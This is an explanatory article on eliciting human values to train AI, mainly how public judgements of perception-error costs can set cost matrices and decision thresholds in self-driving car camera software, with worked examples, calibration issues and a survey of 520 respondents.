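# Eliciting human values to train AI: learning from users' values and ways of thinking, and its limits

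## From winning users' acceptance to learning from their values

Value elicitation, in the development of artificial intelligence (AI), is the practice of asking people for their values or judgements and using the answers to configure or train a system. People might, for example, fill in a survey, choose between two options, label a picture or give an interview. This differs from the older and much larger body of work on whether people will accept a system that engineers have already built.

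At dusk, a self-driving car's front camera captures an image with a dark shape low in the frame. The software computes a 55% chance that this patch is road and a 45% chance that it is a person, and it has to send one answer or the other to the system that steers and brakes. If it reports a person whenever the chance reaches 45%, the car will brake hard for many shadows, with traffic behind it. If it reports whichever is more likely, the car will sometimes drive on towards somebody lying in the road. Better cameras make such cases rarer but don't eliminate them, so before the car left the factory someone must have decided how cautious it should be, perhaps after long thought, perhaps only by leaving a default setting unchanged.

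Acceptance research measures people's willingness to use or tolerate a technology as it is, for example by asking the public whether they would ride in a self-driving car. Value elicitation uses people's answers to change the technology. Researchers might ask how cautious the car should be about dark shapes, then adjust its software to match.

### Asking whether people will use it

In *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, Davis (1989) proposed the Technology Acceptance Model, which became the core of acceptance research. As Marikyan and Papagiannidis (2023) summarize it in *Technology Acceptance Model*, people take up a technology if they intend to, and they intend to if they find it useful for the task and easy to use. In Davis's two studies, ease of use correlated with current use at 0.45 and with future use at 0.59, where 1 would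 be a perfect correlation. Usefulness correlated with use more strongly, and Davis suspected that ease of use matters largely because it makes a tool seem more useful.

The model's practical purpose was to get computer systems used. *User Acceptance of Computer Technology* (1989), a companion study, found that after 14 weeks people's intentions to use a system correlated with their actual use at 0.63, and that perceived usefulness explained more than half of the variation in those intentions. It offered these results to help evaluate systems and guide managers whose organisations had computers that people weren't using enough.

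Researchers have since applied the model to self-driving cars. According to the literature review in *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026), usefulness remains a stronger predictor than ease of use, and later studies added trust, which in one study influenced attitudes more than usefulness did. In *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles*, Saravanos (2026) used a survey from 17 countries about cars that drive themselves under certain conditions but need a human ready to take over. People's intention to use these cars depended mainly on expected performance, other people's views, and enjoyment.

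Acceptance questionnaires gather little that engineers could use to change the software. *From Trial to Deployment* (2025), a survey about robot taxis already in full operation, asked people how far they agreed with statements such as "I think ATs [autonomous taxis] are safe to use". About 66% agreed or strongly agreed, some 30% were neutral and 5% disagreed. The survey also found that 59% planned to use the taxis regularly. Such figures are very useful to an operator, but an engineer can't tell from them whether the people who disagreed thought the taxis braked too late or too often, which would require opposite fixes.

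Intention to use also measures only users' attitudes, which leaves out the person on the dark road. A car could score very well on usefulness, social approval and enjoyment while being a little too likely to classify people as tarmac, and those measures would miss the problem unless passengers happened to notice it. Acceptance research is still worthwhile, because a very safe car can't protect anyone if nobody will ride in it, but it addresses a different question.

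### Value sensitive design

Designers tried to bring people's values into technology long before anyone trained neural networks on them. Liao and Muller (2019), in *Enabling Value Sensitive AI Systems through Participatory Design Fictions*, trace the main tradition, value sensitive design, to work by Batya Friedman in 1996. Value sensitive design treats human values as a criterion of good design throughout the design process, alongside performance and usability.

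The method has three parts, which designers repeat. In a conceptual investigation, they ask which values are at stake and whose. In an empirical investigation, they find out how the people concerned understand those values in context and which they prioritize. In a technical investigation, they examine how particular design features support or hinder those values. For the car, that might mean naming safety and ease of travel as the values at stake, interviewing people about how they weigh them, and working out how a more cautious camera setting affects each. Friedman's approach also covers indirect stakeholders, people a technology affects even though they never use it, such as pedestrians in the car example.

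An early version of value sensitive design recommended twelve values, including welfare, ownership, autonomy and privacy. Liao and Muller report criticisms that designers lack the grounds to lay down values for complex technologies and changing societies, and that the list leans towards Western, liberal and civic ideals. Later practitioners relied more on interviews and card exercises to elicit values from the people concerned.

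Value sensitive design, though, mostly produces guidance for designers, who must still translate "respect pedestrians' safety" into a setting. Liao and Muller wanted a more direct way to get values into systems. They note that AI researchers have either written values into systems as rules or constraints, or had systems learn values from large collections of human choices. Rules tend to be too rigid for nuanced cases, and researchers who use general collections of choices still need to understand the particular field and the people in it. Liao and Muller proposed giving people unfinished stories about a future technology, such as one about a couple choosing the traits of a robot nanny, and having them write the missing part. Researchers could turn the values that emerged into constraints, or use them to write better scenarios for collecting decisions that a system could learn from. The proposal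 drew on one short workshop with six volunteers, so it was more a sketch than a test, but it has the basic structure of value elicitation, in which people's answers become part of the system.

### Values, preferences and judgements

What exactly do people supply when they answer? Three words get mixed up here, and the mixing has consequences.

A *value* is a lasting view about what matters that guides many decisions, such as "nobody should die so that I can get to work faster." A *preference* is a ranking of options, as when a passenger who has tried two cars prefers the one that brakes less often. A *judgement* is a verdict on a particular case, such as "in this picture, mistaking the child for road would be a very serious error."

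The same passenger can hold all of these at once, and they may conflict. A company that trains its cars on ride ratings collects preferences for smoothness, and may end up with a car that brakes less often than the passenger would think right if someone showed her the child. The ratings didn't measure the value, so she hasn't contradicted herself. Judgements of particular cases are closer to the value, but they too are only evidence of it, and rather noisy evidence if the question is hard or the picture is unclear.

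According to a research brief from the Technical University of Munich, IEAI (2026), most AI systems in wide use are built on the assumption, stated or not, that by following people's preferences, a system will follow their values. But the brief points out that preferences differ in how well they reflect what people need and want.

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, looked for that assumption in research on value alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. Starting from four heavily cited papers, they gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, kept the 94 that dealt substantively with values, and had two people assess each one using thirteen questions. Of the 94 papers, 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values. 82% used preferences as a proxy for values, and only 9% started from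 principles, meaning ideals or standards such as truth or human rights. Yet 90% treated values as measurable, 91% named no particular group of people whose values the system should follow, and 87% used some form of utility maximisation, which here means training the system to increase a score it is given.

A few researchers were candid about whose preferences they had used. Smart and colleagues quote a 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions, in which the researchers acknowledged that they had fitted the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labellers and researchers, rather than to human values more broadly.

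The two readers agreed 75.1% of the time on whether a paper defines value, but because most answers were "no", they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.22, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For preferences against principles, agreement was 85.5% and kappa was 0.47, so the 82% looks more reliable than the 79%. Smart and colleagues report overall agreement of around 85%, but the fifteen rates they print average about 70%.

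The sample also leans towards preferences, because three of the four starting papers have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles, and papers that cite them are more likely to work with preferences. A review built differently gives some reassurance. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) found their 172 papers mainly by keyword search and screened for papers that tried to say what value alignment is. Even so, they found the definitions diverse, often shallow and sometimes missing. They were criticising the use of "alignment" rather than "values", the audit's concern, and a single person did the coding, but the vagueness is clearly not just a product of where Smart and colleagues started. I would treat the exact shares with caution, but it seems safe to say that much of this research trains on preferences without asking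 what they are preferences *for*.

### What the camera software computes

To see where an answer from the public could enter a car's software, we need to know roughly how that software recognises things. An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures, or parts of them, into a fixed list of classes such as road, building, car and person. People label the parts of many street photographs by hand, and engineers train a neural network on the result rather than writing rules for what a person looks like. The network is a long chain of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers. It takes in pixel colours and produces one number per class, scaled so that these outputs add up to 1. During training, an automatic procedure compares the output with the human label and shifts the adjustable numbers slightly, so that the correct class would score a little higher next time. After many such corrections,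 the network can give useful probabilities for streets it has never processed before.

Driving software often does this for every pixel, a task called semantic segmentation. Chan, Rottmann and colleagues (2019), in *The Ethical Dilemma When Not Setting up Cost Based Decision Rules*, stress that the network's output at this stage is still a probability for each class. A separate rule then picks one class to report, usually the most probable. That rule treats every kind of mistake as equally bad unless someone assigns each kind a confusion cost, a number for how bad it is.

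A system that detects pedestrians can report one where there is none (a *false positive*, or false alarm) or fail to report one who is there (a *false negative*, or miss). Suppose a set of test images contains 100 pedestrians, and the system finds 95 of them and raises 10 false alarms. It has missed 5 people and reported a pedestrian 105 times.

*Recall* is the share of real pedestrians that the system finds:

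recall = 95 / 100 = 95%

*Precision* is the share of its reports that are correct:

precision = 95 / (95 + 10) = 95 / 105 ≈ 90%

Now an engineer makes the system more cautious, so that a lower probability is enough for it to report a person. It will find at least as many pedestrians as before, and it will usually raise more false alarms too. With invented but not outlandish numbers:

| Setting | Found | Missed | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
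|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95 | 5 | 10 | 95% | 90% |
| More cautious | 99 | 1 | 60 | 99% | 62% |

The cautious setting finds four more people but raises fifty more false alarms, each of which might mean a sudden stop. We can't tell from these counts alone which setting is better. Overall accuracy doesn't help much either. If the test images contain 10,000 objects and only 100 are pedestrians, a system that never reports a pedestrian is correct for 99% of the objects but has zero recall. Someone has to decide how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid missing one person, and that is a judgement about what matters, which people outside the engineering team can also make.

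### The steps, in order

Getting such judgements into a system takes five steps, and a failure early on tends to spoil whatever follows.

1. **Choose the point of entry.** Developers decide what the answers will change. In the car it might be the labels on the training photographs, or the rule that turns probabilities into a report.
2. **Ask.** They put a question that people can understand and that still yields something the system can use. These demands often conflict, as they did in a public survey about how serious each mistake of a car's vision would be.
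3. **Check.** They find out whether the answers mean anything, for instance by showing people the same case twice. Someone who calls a mistake harmless on Monday and fatal on Thursday has not yet supplied a setting for a car.
4. **Combine.** A car runs on one setting at a time, and people disagree. Developers must decide whose answers count and how to get from hundreds of them to one rule.
5. **Test.** They run the altered system on images whose contents they know and count the misses and the false alarms. People who asked for more caution may not have got it.

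## Where value judgements enter a perception system

Before a car's camera software can report anything, engineers fix a list of classes, collect and label photographs, choose what the training procedure will penalise, and pick a rule for turning probabilities into a report. *What Should AI See?* (Chan, Dardashti and colleagues, 2022) describes such decisions as gateways for ethical difficulties. The public's answers could change any of these decisions, but the decisions differ a good deal in what they can express and in how much work they take to change.

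### The list of classes

Cityscapes, a public collection of street photographs from 50 European cities, sorts pixels into 19 classes. A network trained on it outputs a probability for "person" but none for "child", which isn't one of the classes. Someone who thinks cars should take extra care around children can't build that view into any later stage of the system, because the network gives no probability that a person is a child.

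Splitting a class takes more work than merging classes. To add "child", developers would have to have people relabel everyone in the 2,975 training photographs, then train the network again. To merge classes, they can treat several as one after training. Chan and colleagues did this in their 2019 experiment, reducing the 19 classes to six groups, such as humans and static objects. Each pair of classes needs two confusion costs, one for each direction of the mistake, so 19 classes need 342 numbers and six groups need 30. The experimenters also dropped "sky" without retraining, by giving every report of it a prohibitive cost of 1,000, because they judged that overlooking the sky endangers nobody.

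### Photographs and labels

A network's probabilities depend partly on how often each class appears in its training photographs. Road fills a large share of the pixels in a street scene, while people and traffic signs fill a very small share. When a patch of the image is unclear, the probabilities favour the common classes, so rare classes tend to be missed under a rule that reports the most probable class.

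Developers can respond by collecting more pictures of people at dusk. This is the most useful change when the network can't tell a person from a shadow, because no later adjustment can give it that ability. It is also slow, since somebody has to take the photographs and label them by hand, and it is an imprecise way to express a value judgement. Extra pictures of people make the network better at recognising them but also raise the probabilities it assigns to "person", so developers can't tell from the photographs how much more cautious the network has become. Developers also have to decide whether a face on a poster counts as a person, and whether labellers should record facts or verdicts.

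Developers can also leave the photographs unchanged and cancel the effect of class frequency afterwards, by dividing each class's probability by its share of the training data and reporting the class with the highest result. *Application of Decision Rules for Handling Class Imbalance in Semantic Segmentation* (2019), an earlier study by the same group, tested this on rare classes. The network overlooked 36% of rare-class segments (connected patches of one class) when it reported the most probable class and 17% when it divided out frequency, but the second method also produced many more false reports.

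That correction effectively sets the penalty for missing a class at 1 divided by the class's frequency, so it is less neutral than it looks. The penalty for missing a person would be 100 if people filled 1% of the training pixels, but 50 if the photographers had chosen busier streets where people filled 2%. Overlooking a pedestrian surely doesn't become half as bad because the photographs came from a busier street.

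### Weights in the training objective

Each correction during training is meant to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the network's output was. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave the correct class. A probability of 90% gives a loss of about 0.1, and 10% gives about 2.3. Engineers who care more about one class can multiply its losses by a weight, so that errors on pictures of people, for example, count 99 times as much as errors on anything else.

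The weight changes what the outputs mean. Suppose there is truly a 10% chance that a patch shows a person. With a weight of 99, the output that minimises the expected loss is

(99 × 0.10) / (99 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.90) ≈ 92%

The software will now report a person, as the engineers wanted, but the 92% is no longer the chance that a person is there. A class weight can raise the penalty for all mistakes about people, but it can't make the penalty for mistaking a person for road higher than the penalty for mistaking a person for a cyclist. Engineers also have to retrain the model each time they change the weight.

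There is evidence that training a network with a weighted loss can make it perform worse on that same loss. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) trained networks on chest X-rays and on a standard set of everyday pictures, giving one class 99 times the weight of any other. They compared this with training without weights and then applying the weights to the trained network's outputs. For pneumonia, the average weighted loss over five runs was 0.805 with weighted training and 0.749 with the weights applied afterwards, about 7% lower. For pictures of cats, applying the weights afterwards gave a loss 27% lower than weighted training.

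They attribute this to heavy weights flattening the differences between outputs. With a weight of 99, a patient whose true chance of pneumonia is 10% should get an output of 92%, and a patient at 50% should get 99%. Learning to tell these two patients apart therefore reduces the loss very little, so training, which works by reducing the loss, does little to teach the distinction. The practical difference is smaller than the losses suggest. When Autor and colleagues scored the final diagnoses instead of the probabilities, adjusting afterwards improved the pneumonia score from 0.292 to 0.309 and made no difference on average for two of the other conditions. None of their images were street scenes, but the result still favours leaving the values out of training and applying them afterwards, when they are also much easier to change.

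### The rule that turns probabilities into a report

To write this rule down, let x be the picture, p(y|x) the probability that the network gives to class y, and c(k,y) the confusion cost of reporting class k when the true class is y. A correct report has no confusion cost, so c(k,k) = 0. The table of all the values c(k,y) is the *cost matrix*.

The software can't know what a report will cost, because that depends on what is really there, but it can compute an average over the possibilities:

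expected cost of reporting k = sum over all classes y of c(k,y) × p(y|x)

The *cost-based decision rule* reports the class for which this sum is smallest.

Chan and colleagues illustrate it with a patch that is either street, at 60%, or a dog, at 40%. They suppose that missing the dog is twice as bad as imagining one, so c(street, dog) = 2 and c(dog, street) = 1. Then:

- reporting "street" has an expected cost of 0 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.4 = 0.8
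- reporting "dog" has an expected cost of 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.4 = 0.6

The software reports a dog, even though street is more probable.

Now let every mistake cost 1. The sum for class k then contains the probability of every class except k, and since all the probabilities add up to 1,

expected cost of reporting k = 1 − p(k|x)

This is smallest when p(k|x) is largest, so the rule reports the most probable class. The usual default is therefore a cost-based rule with all costs equal. Chan and colleagues call it "robotistic", though *equal-cost rule* is a plainer name. A company that never discusses confusion costs still sells a car that gives the same cost to mistaking a person for road as to mistaking road for a person, which hardly anyone would choose if asked. In 2022 the same researchers noted that none of the German, European or international ethics recommendations they had consulted on autonomous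 driving explicitly mentioned the problem.

With two classes, the rule reduces to a single threshold. Let p be the probability of a person and 1 − p the probability of road, and let r be the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. Setting the cost of a false alarm at 1, reporting a person has an expected cost of 1 − p, and reporting road has an expected cost of r × p. Reporting a person is cheaper when

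1 − p < r × p, which is the same as p > 1 / (1 + r)

| How much worse is a miss? (r) | Report a person when p exceeds |
|---|---|
| equally bad (1) | 50% |
| twice as bad (2) | 33% |
| 9 times | 10% |
| 99 times | 1% |
| 999 times | 0.1% |

The dark shape at dusk has a 45% chance of being a person, so the system's report changes from road to person once a miss counts as more than about 1.2 times as bad as a false alarm. Only the ratio matters in the formula, so someone who rates both mistakes ten times worse, because anything involving a person feels serious, does not make the car more cautious.

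This rule is the easiest point of entry to change. Engineers replace a table of numbers without changing the network, and they can undo the change just as quickly. The table can also set a different penalty for each pair of classes, which class weights can't do. But the rule only trades one kind of mistake for another. If the network gives a person in dark clothes a probability of 0.001%, no reasonable penalty will make the system label them as a person. The table also contains no distances or speeds, so missing a pedestrian carries the same penalty at 5 metres as at 50.

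### Three cost matrices on one network

In 2019, Chan and colleagues tested the effect of changing only the cost matrix. They ran a network that others had trained on Cityscapes on the dataset's validation images, comparing the equal-cost matrix with two of their own. Their "altruistic" matrix prioritised all road users, especially pedestrians. In it, mistaking a person for driveable ground cost 1,000, while mistaking a static object, such as a building, for driveable ground cost 10. Their "egoistic" matrix prioritised the car's passenger and swapped those two costs, presumably because hitting a wall can hurt a passenger more than hitting a pedestrian can.

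The results below are for pixels showing people, in the region of the image where road is usually the most common class. The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages, per 10,000 pixels that really show a person.

| Cost matrix | Precision | Recall | Person pixels missed | Pixels falsely reported as person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 41.12% | 99.81% | 19 | about 14,300 |
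| Equal-cost | 89.87% | 94.98% | 502 | about 1,070 |
| Egoistic | 93.88% | 70.07% | 2,993 | about 460 |

Compared with the equal-cost matrix, the altruistic matrix recovers 483 person pixels but adds about 13,200 false ones, roughly 27 for each pixel recovered. The egoistic matrix removes about 610 false person pixels but loses nearly 2,500 real ones. Its recall for people falls further on the pavement, to 54.81%.

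These figures are for pixels, but the car needs to avoid whole people. The pixels that the network confused mostly belonged to people who were partly hidden, behind cars or round corners, so a recall of 95% doesn't mean that the network missed one pedestrian in twenty. When the researchers counted whole segments, they found the same pattern. With the altruistic matrix, the network missed almost no people but detected many who weren't there, and it reported almost no people when it used the egoistic matrix.

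The altruistic matrix protected people best, but it also had the less expected effect of making the system report many nonexistent buildings in the street region. Precision for buildings there was 80.99% with equal costs and 22.56% with the altruistic matrix, and recall also fell slightly. Because every pixel gets exactly one report, the costs for one class can't be set in isolation, but someone answering a question about pedestrians is unlikely to have buildings in mind.

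The experiment shows that the choice of costs matters a great deal, but it didn't measure anyone's actual costs. The researchers set both matrices ad hoc and wrote that the matrices weren't meant to represent either attitude accurately. They also didn't connect the network to a driving system, so we don't know how often the altruistic car would have braked unnecessarily.

When the group later asked the public for costs, they offered a scale that ran up to 1,000,000, because the network's reports had changed gradually only with costs on an exponential scale. They attributed this to the architecture of deep networks. Such networks probably behave this way because they output few middling probabilities. If the software gives road 99.9% and a person 0.1%, a miss has to be more than 999 times as bad as a false alarm before the software reports a person. That threshold would be appropriate if the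 chance of a person really were 0.1%.

### Calibration

A network is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often its predictions are correct. For example, about 10% of the patches it gives a 10% chance of being a person should be people. An *overconfident* network gives probabilities that are too close to 0 or 1.

Suppose the public decides that a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, so the software should report a person whenever the probability is above 1/20, or 5%. The software gives each of 1,000 patches a 2% chance of being a person, but the network is overconfident and 10% of them are people. Since 2% is below the threshold, the software reports road every time and misses 100 people, which is as bad as 1,900 false alarms. Reporting a person every time would have raised only 900 false alarms. The software's choice was therefore more than twice as bad by the public's own standard,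 even though it used the weighting they wanted.

The equal-cost rule would have hidden this fault, because the system reports road, the most probable class, whether the chance of a person is 2% or 10%. Poor calibration causes harm when somebody tries to use unequal costs. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026), which uses the same threshold formula, notes more generally that fixed thresholds can't guarantee error rates when a classifier is overconfident.

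Neural networks are often overconfident. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that calibration had been getting worse even as networks classified more accurately, and recommended a simple repair called *temperature scaling*. The software divides the network's raw scores by one number, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme without changing their order. Engineers choose the temperature that best fits a set of labelled pictures kept out of training.

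Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation*, tested ways of correcting a network's confidence on Cityscapes. For a single network, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 6.3 percentage points. On a measure that accounts for distance from the edges of objects, such as where a leg meets the tarmac, it was 18.2. Combining five networks reduced the average gap to between 4.4 and 5.8 points, and temperature scaling, fitted on only 50 images, reduced it to about 1. The edge measure improved too, but only to between 7 and 8 points. More flexible corrections can change which class the network ranks highest, and several of those tested lowered the overlap between the reported and true segments from 79.4% to between 70% and 74%.

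The repair is easy and works fairly well, but a low average gap between confidence and accuracy doesn't mean that all the network's probabilities are reliable. The usual measure checks only the network's confidence in the class it ranks first. A rule that weighs how bad each mistake would be often depends on a class ranked second or third, such as the 2% for a person in a patch that is probably road, and those small probabilities can be wrong even when the average gap is low. Road conditions also change, and *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that most models were slightly overconfident on familiar data and became more so as the data moved away from what they had trained on. A temperature that engineers fitted on clear days may therefore be too low in fog. The problem also affects LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses. *Invascal* (2026) found a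 standard LiDAR network "clearly overconfident".

*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) points out that even perfect calibration only controls averages. Suppose the network gives 10% to 1,000 patches, of which half are tree shadows with a 1% chance of being a person and half are upright shapes with a 19% chance. The 10% is correct for the group. With the threshold at 5%, the car treats all 1,000 as people, including 500 shadows that it should have ignored. No choice of costs will separate the two kinds of patch. The developers need a better network to do that, so they have to go back to the photographs.

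### Building consequences into training

A cost matrix covers mistakes about what an object is, but a car can also misjudge where it is. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) concerns software that draws a three-dimensional box around each vehicle or person. If the box for a truck is a metre too close, the car brakes a little early, but if it is a metre too far away, the car may hit the truck. Standard training can treat the two errors alike because it scores a box by its overlap with the true one, which can be the same in both cases.

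They changed the score so that the near side of an object counts for more. Seen from above, each point of the true box gets the weight

(distance from the car to the box's centre / distance from the car to the point)^α

where α sets how strongly nearness matters. Take a truck whose centre is 10 metres away, with its near end at 8 metres and its far end at 12. With α = 2, a point at the near end weighs (10/8)² ≈ 1.56 and a point at the far end (10/12)² ≈ 0.69. With α = 4 the weights are about 2.44 and 0.48. The new score, *ego-centric intersection-over-union* (EC-IoU), is

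weighted overlap / (weighted area of the true box + area of the predicted box − plain overlap)

Training penalises a predicted box more for failing to cover an object's near end than its far end, so the boxes shift towards the car.

Liao and colleagues added a loss based on this score to the training of SparseDrive, an existing model that handles everything from recognising objects to planning the car's path. Its old detection loss penalised the plain difference between the predicted and true boxes, and the new one was the sum of the two:

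detection loss = plain box difference + EC-IoU loss

The model's other losses, for mapping, predicting motion, planning and judging depth, stayed the same. On nuScenes, a public benchmark of recorded driving, the collision rate of planned paths fell from 0.111% to 0.086% with α = 2 and to 0.078% with α = 4, the latter a 29.7% reduction. General detection quality fell slightly, from 52.43% to 51.46% on the benchmark's own score. One training run took only about four hours on four graphics processors.

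Collisions fell by nearly 30%, which is impressive, but the base was low, and the drop was from about 11 in 10,000 to about 8. The figures are averages over ten training runs, so a lucky run is an unlikely explanation, but they come from a benchmark and not from cars on the road. Liao and colleagues call for work on unfamiliar and rare conditions.

The result also seems to conflict with Autor and colleagues' finding that building priorities into training can backfire, but the two studies made different comparisons. Autor and colleagues compared weighting during training with weighting afterwards, while Liao and colleagues compared it with no weighting at all. Liao and colleagues didn't report what would have happened if they had shifted every finished box a little towards the car. There is also less to adjust afterwards when a model plans the path itself, because the detector and the planner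 learn together. Priorities about position may well belong in training, even if the final rule is the better place for priorities about classes.

Engineers set all the priorities in this work. Liao and colleagues decided that distance from the car should stand for danger, and they chose to try 2 and 4 for the exponent α. Their formula has no term for what the object is, so it doesn't distinguish a child from a parked truck. Nobody asked passengers or pedestrians, which would have been hard because few people have a view on whether the exponent should be 2 or 4. A confusion cost is closer to something people can judge, namely how much worse it is to miss a person than to brake for a shadow.

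## Asking the public how serious each perception error is

Between June 2019 and November 2020, Chan and colleagues surveyed 520 people online about how serious it would be if a self-driving car's camera software mistook one thing for another. They turned the answers into cost matrices, applied the matrices to a trained network, and counted the people that it then failed to detect. This allows a comparison between the respondents' stated priorities and the effects of applying them.

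### What respondents saw and entered

Each question showed a Cityscapes street photograph with one object marked, such as a pedestrian. The researchers had merged the classes into six groups: driveable ground (the road); other ground, such as pavement; static objects, such as buildings; traffic lights and signs; humans (including riders); and vehicles (including bicycles). A marked pedestrian therefore came with five sliders, one for each of the other groups that the software might wrongly report.

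People used a slider with seven positions to rate how serious each mistake was compared with a harmless one, confusing a car with a bus. A rating of 1 was labelled "marginal" and meant the mistake was no worse than that. A rating of 10 meant it was ten times worse and was labelled "nearly harmless", 100 was "fairly harmless", and so on up to 1,000,000, which was "fatal". The researchers showed these raw multiples instead of converting answers from a friendlier scale because the usual default hides the weights it gives to mistakes, and they didn't want to do the same. They also wanted to find out whether people need technical knowledge to set such numbers.

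A computer randomly assigned each respondent one of two perspectives, a passenger in the self-driving car or an external road user, which they kept throughout. Both groups saw the same photographs, taken from a car, and only a line of text told the external group to imagine standing outside it. The researchers later listed this as a weakness of the design.

Respondents saw a picture with a person marked when they rated mistaking a person for road, and one with a piece of road marked when they rated mistaking road for a person. They therefore never had to compare the two mistakes side by side, although the decision rule depends on the ratio of their seriousness.

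### Who took part

The respondents were mostly young volunteers. Of those who gave their age, 55% were between 19 and 24, and about 7% were over 29. School was the highest level of education completed for 68%, which suggests that many were students. About 85% had a driving licence. Forty percent studied or worked in the humanities and 24% in technology. Men made up 52% and women 47%.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers may have been unusually interested in the subject, and that the sample came from a restricted region. The sample also does not fully represent the public because it included very few older people, who are more easily hurt in a collision and, according to a study the researchers cite, less confident in automated driving. The comments quoted in the paper are translated from German.

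### From slider settings to cost matrices

The survey produced 5,045 answers, nearly ten per person. Each answer rated one marked object on all five sliders, giving about 25,000 ratings. The researchers recorded each rating as its number of zeros, so that 1,000 became 3, and their formulas average those numbers. Ratings of 100 and 10,000 therefore average to 1,000 instead of 5,050. This is one of several ways to average the ratings.

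For humans and driveable ground, the averages came out as follows. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Respondents | Person mistaken for road | Road mistaken for person | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger perspective | 10^4.74 ≈ 55,000 | 10^3.72 ≈ 5,200 | 10 |
| External perspective | 10^5.51 ≈ 324,000 | 10^4.03 ≈ 10,700 | 30 |
| Women | 10^5.65 ≈ 447,000 | 10^4.14 ≈ 13,800 | 32 |
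| Men | 10^4.60 ≈ 40,000 | 10^3.73 ≈ 5,400 | 7 |

The scale ran to a million, but only the ratios between costs affect the decision, and missing a person came out between 7 and 32 times as bad as a false alarm. If person and road were the only possibilities, the software would report a person when the probability of one was above about 12% with the men's costs, or about 3% with the women's.

These ratios may understate what people meant. Someone who moved the sliders at random would average 10^3, the middle of the scale, so any confusion among respondents pulls every average towards 1,000. Suppose everyone thinks a missed person deserves 1,000,000 and a false alarm 1,000, a ratio of 1,000, but half of the answers are random. The averages become 10^4.5 and 10^3, and the ratio falls to 32. We can't tell how many answers were random, though 29 of the 30 averages in the passenger matrix are fairly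 near the middle, between 10^2.5 and 10^4.12. If many were random, the survey would have made the car less cautious than respondents wanted.

### Differences by perspective and gender

People who took the external perspective rated it as much more serious when the software mistook a person or a vehicle for driveable ground. Women rated most mistakes as more serious than men did, including every mistake in which the software overlooked a human.

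To find out whether such gaps could be luck, the researchers used a simulation-based F-test. It starts from a ratio:

F = variation between the groups / variation within the groups

F is large when the two groups' average ratings are far apart compared with how much people in the same group disagree. To see how large F would get by chance, the researchers randomly reassigned the group labels a million times, keeping the ratings the same, and recalculated F each time. F was larger than in the real data in 0.52% of the shuffles when people were grouped by perspective, and in none when they were grouped by gender.

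These percentages are probably too low. The shuffling seems to have treated the 5,045 answers as independent, but they came from 520 people. Someone who sets every slider high contributes about ten high answers. Shuffling answers one by one breaks up these clusters and so underestimates how large a difference chance can produce. The gender result has more room for error than the perspective result.

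The perspective result is easier to interpret than the gender result. Participants were randomly assigned a perspective, so a real difference must come from the instruction. But the men and women who volunteered may also have differed in what they studied or in how comfortable they were with the sliders.

Chan and colleagues also compared respondents as a whole with the default equal-cost rule. On their summed measure, the gap was 14.40, against 4.02 between the perspectives and 3.64 between women and men. The exact sums are hard to interpret, because the individual differences behind them don't match the gaps between the printed matrices, so the researchers must have rescaled them. They conclude that people can be a fairly homogeneous group compared with the default. That is true, but the comparison is not very demanding, since the default counts mistaking a child for tarmac as no more serious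 than mistaking a fence for a bush.

### What the matrices did to the detection of people

The researchers applied each matrix to a network Nvidia had trained and ran the resulting software on the 500 Cityscapes validation images. They counted the people within 46.5 metres of the car, which they took as the braking distance at 50 km/h, and within 20.6 metres, which they took as the braking distance at 30 km/h. They considered a person overlooked unless the software labelled more than half of that person's pixels as human.

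| Costs | Precision for human pixels | Recall for human pixels | Overlooked within 46.5 m | Overlooked within 20.6 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger perspective | 85.0% | 94.6% | 534 | 77 |
| Men | 85.6% | 94.2% | 550 | 79 |
| Women | 86.0% | 94.0% | 599 | 81 |
| External perspective | 86.2% | 93.7% | 607 | 82 |
| Equal-cost rule | 88.2% | 91.8% | 745 | 90 |

Every group's costs made the software more sensitive to people than the equal-cost rule did. With the passenger matrix, it overlooked 211 fewer people in the larger zone, a 28% reduction, and 13 fewer in the smaller one. Chan and colleagues report a total of 2,394 people in the larger zone, but they also describe 534 overlooked people as 13.5%, which implies a total of about 3,950. The total or the percentages must be wrong, but this doesn't affect the comparison between rows.

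Precision, however, fell by 3.2 percentage points with the passenger matrix. The published pixel counts imply that the software wrongly labelled about 36% more pixels as human, or about 1.6 false pixels for each correct one gained. The group's "altruistic" matrix of 2019 had added roughly 27 false pixels for each correct one, although that figure covered only the street region of the image. The average overlap between reported and true areas, over all classes, also fell from 90.0% with equal costs to 81.6% with the costs of all respondents together.

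The change also looks more dramatic in the counts than in the images. Chan and colleagues found that the labelled pictures looked nearly identical, apart from slightly larger outlines around people. A slightly larger outline can cover 55% of a person's pixels instead of 45%, which is enough to count them as detected rather than overlooked. The equal-cost system may have missed some of the 211 people entirely, but it had probably already labelled about half the pixels of others. The test also covered only camera software. Real cars may also have radar, lidar and ultrasonic sensors, so a car won't necessarily hit a person its camera software misses.

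### Why higher costs for missing people led to more missed people

The external group and the women rated overlooking people as more serious than the passenger group and the men did, yet using their matrices led to more overlooked people. Chan and colleagues call this somewhat surprising. Their explanation is that these groups also rated it worse to report a person who wasn't there, which partly cancels the effect of their higher ratings for missing someone.

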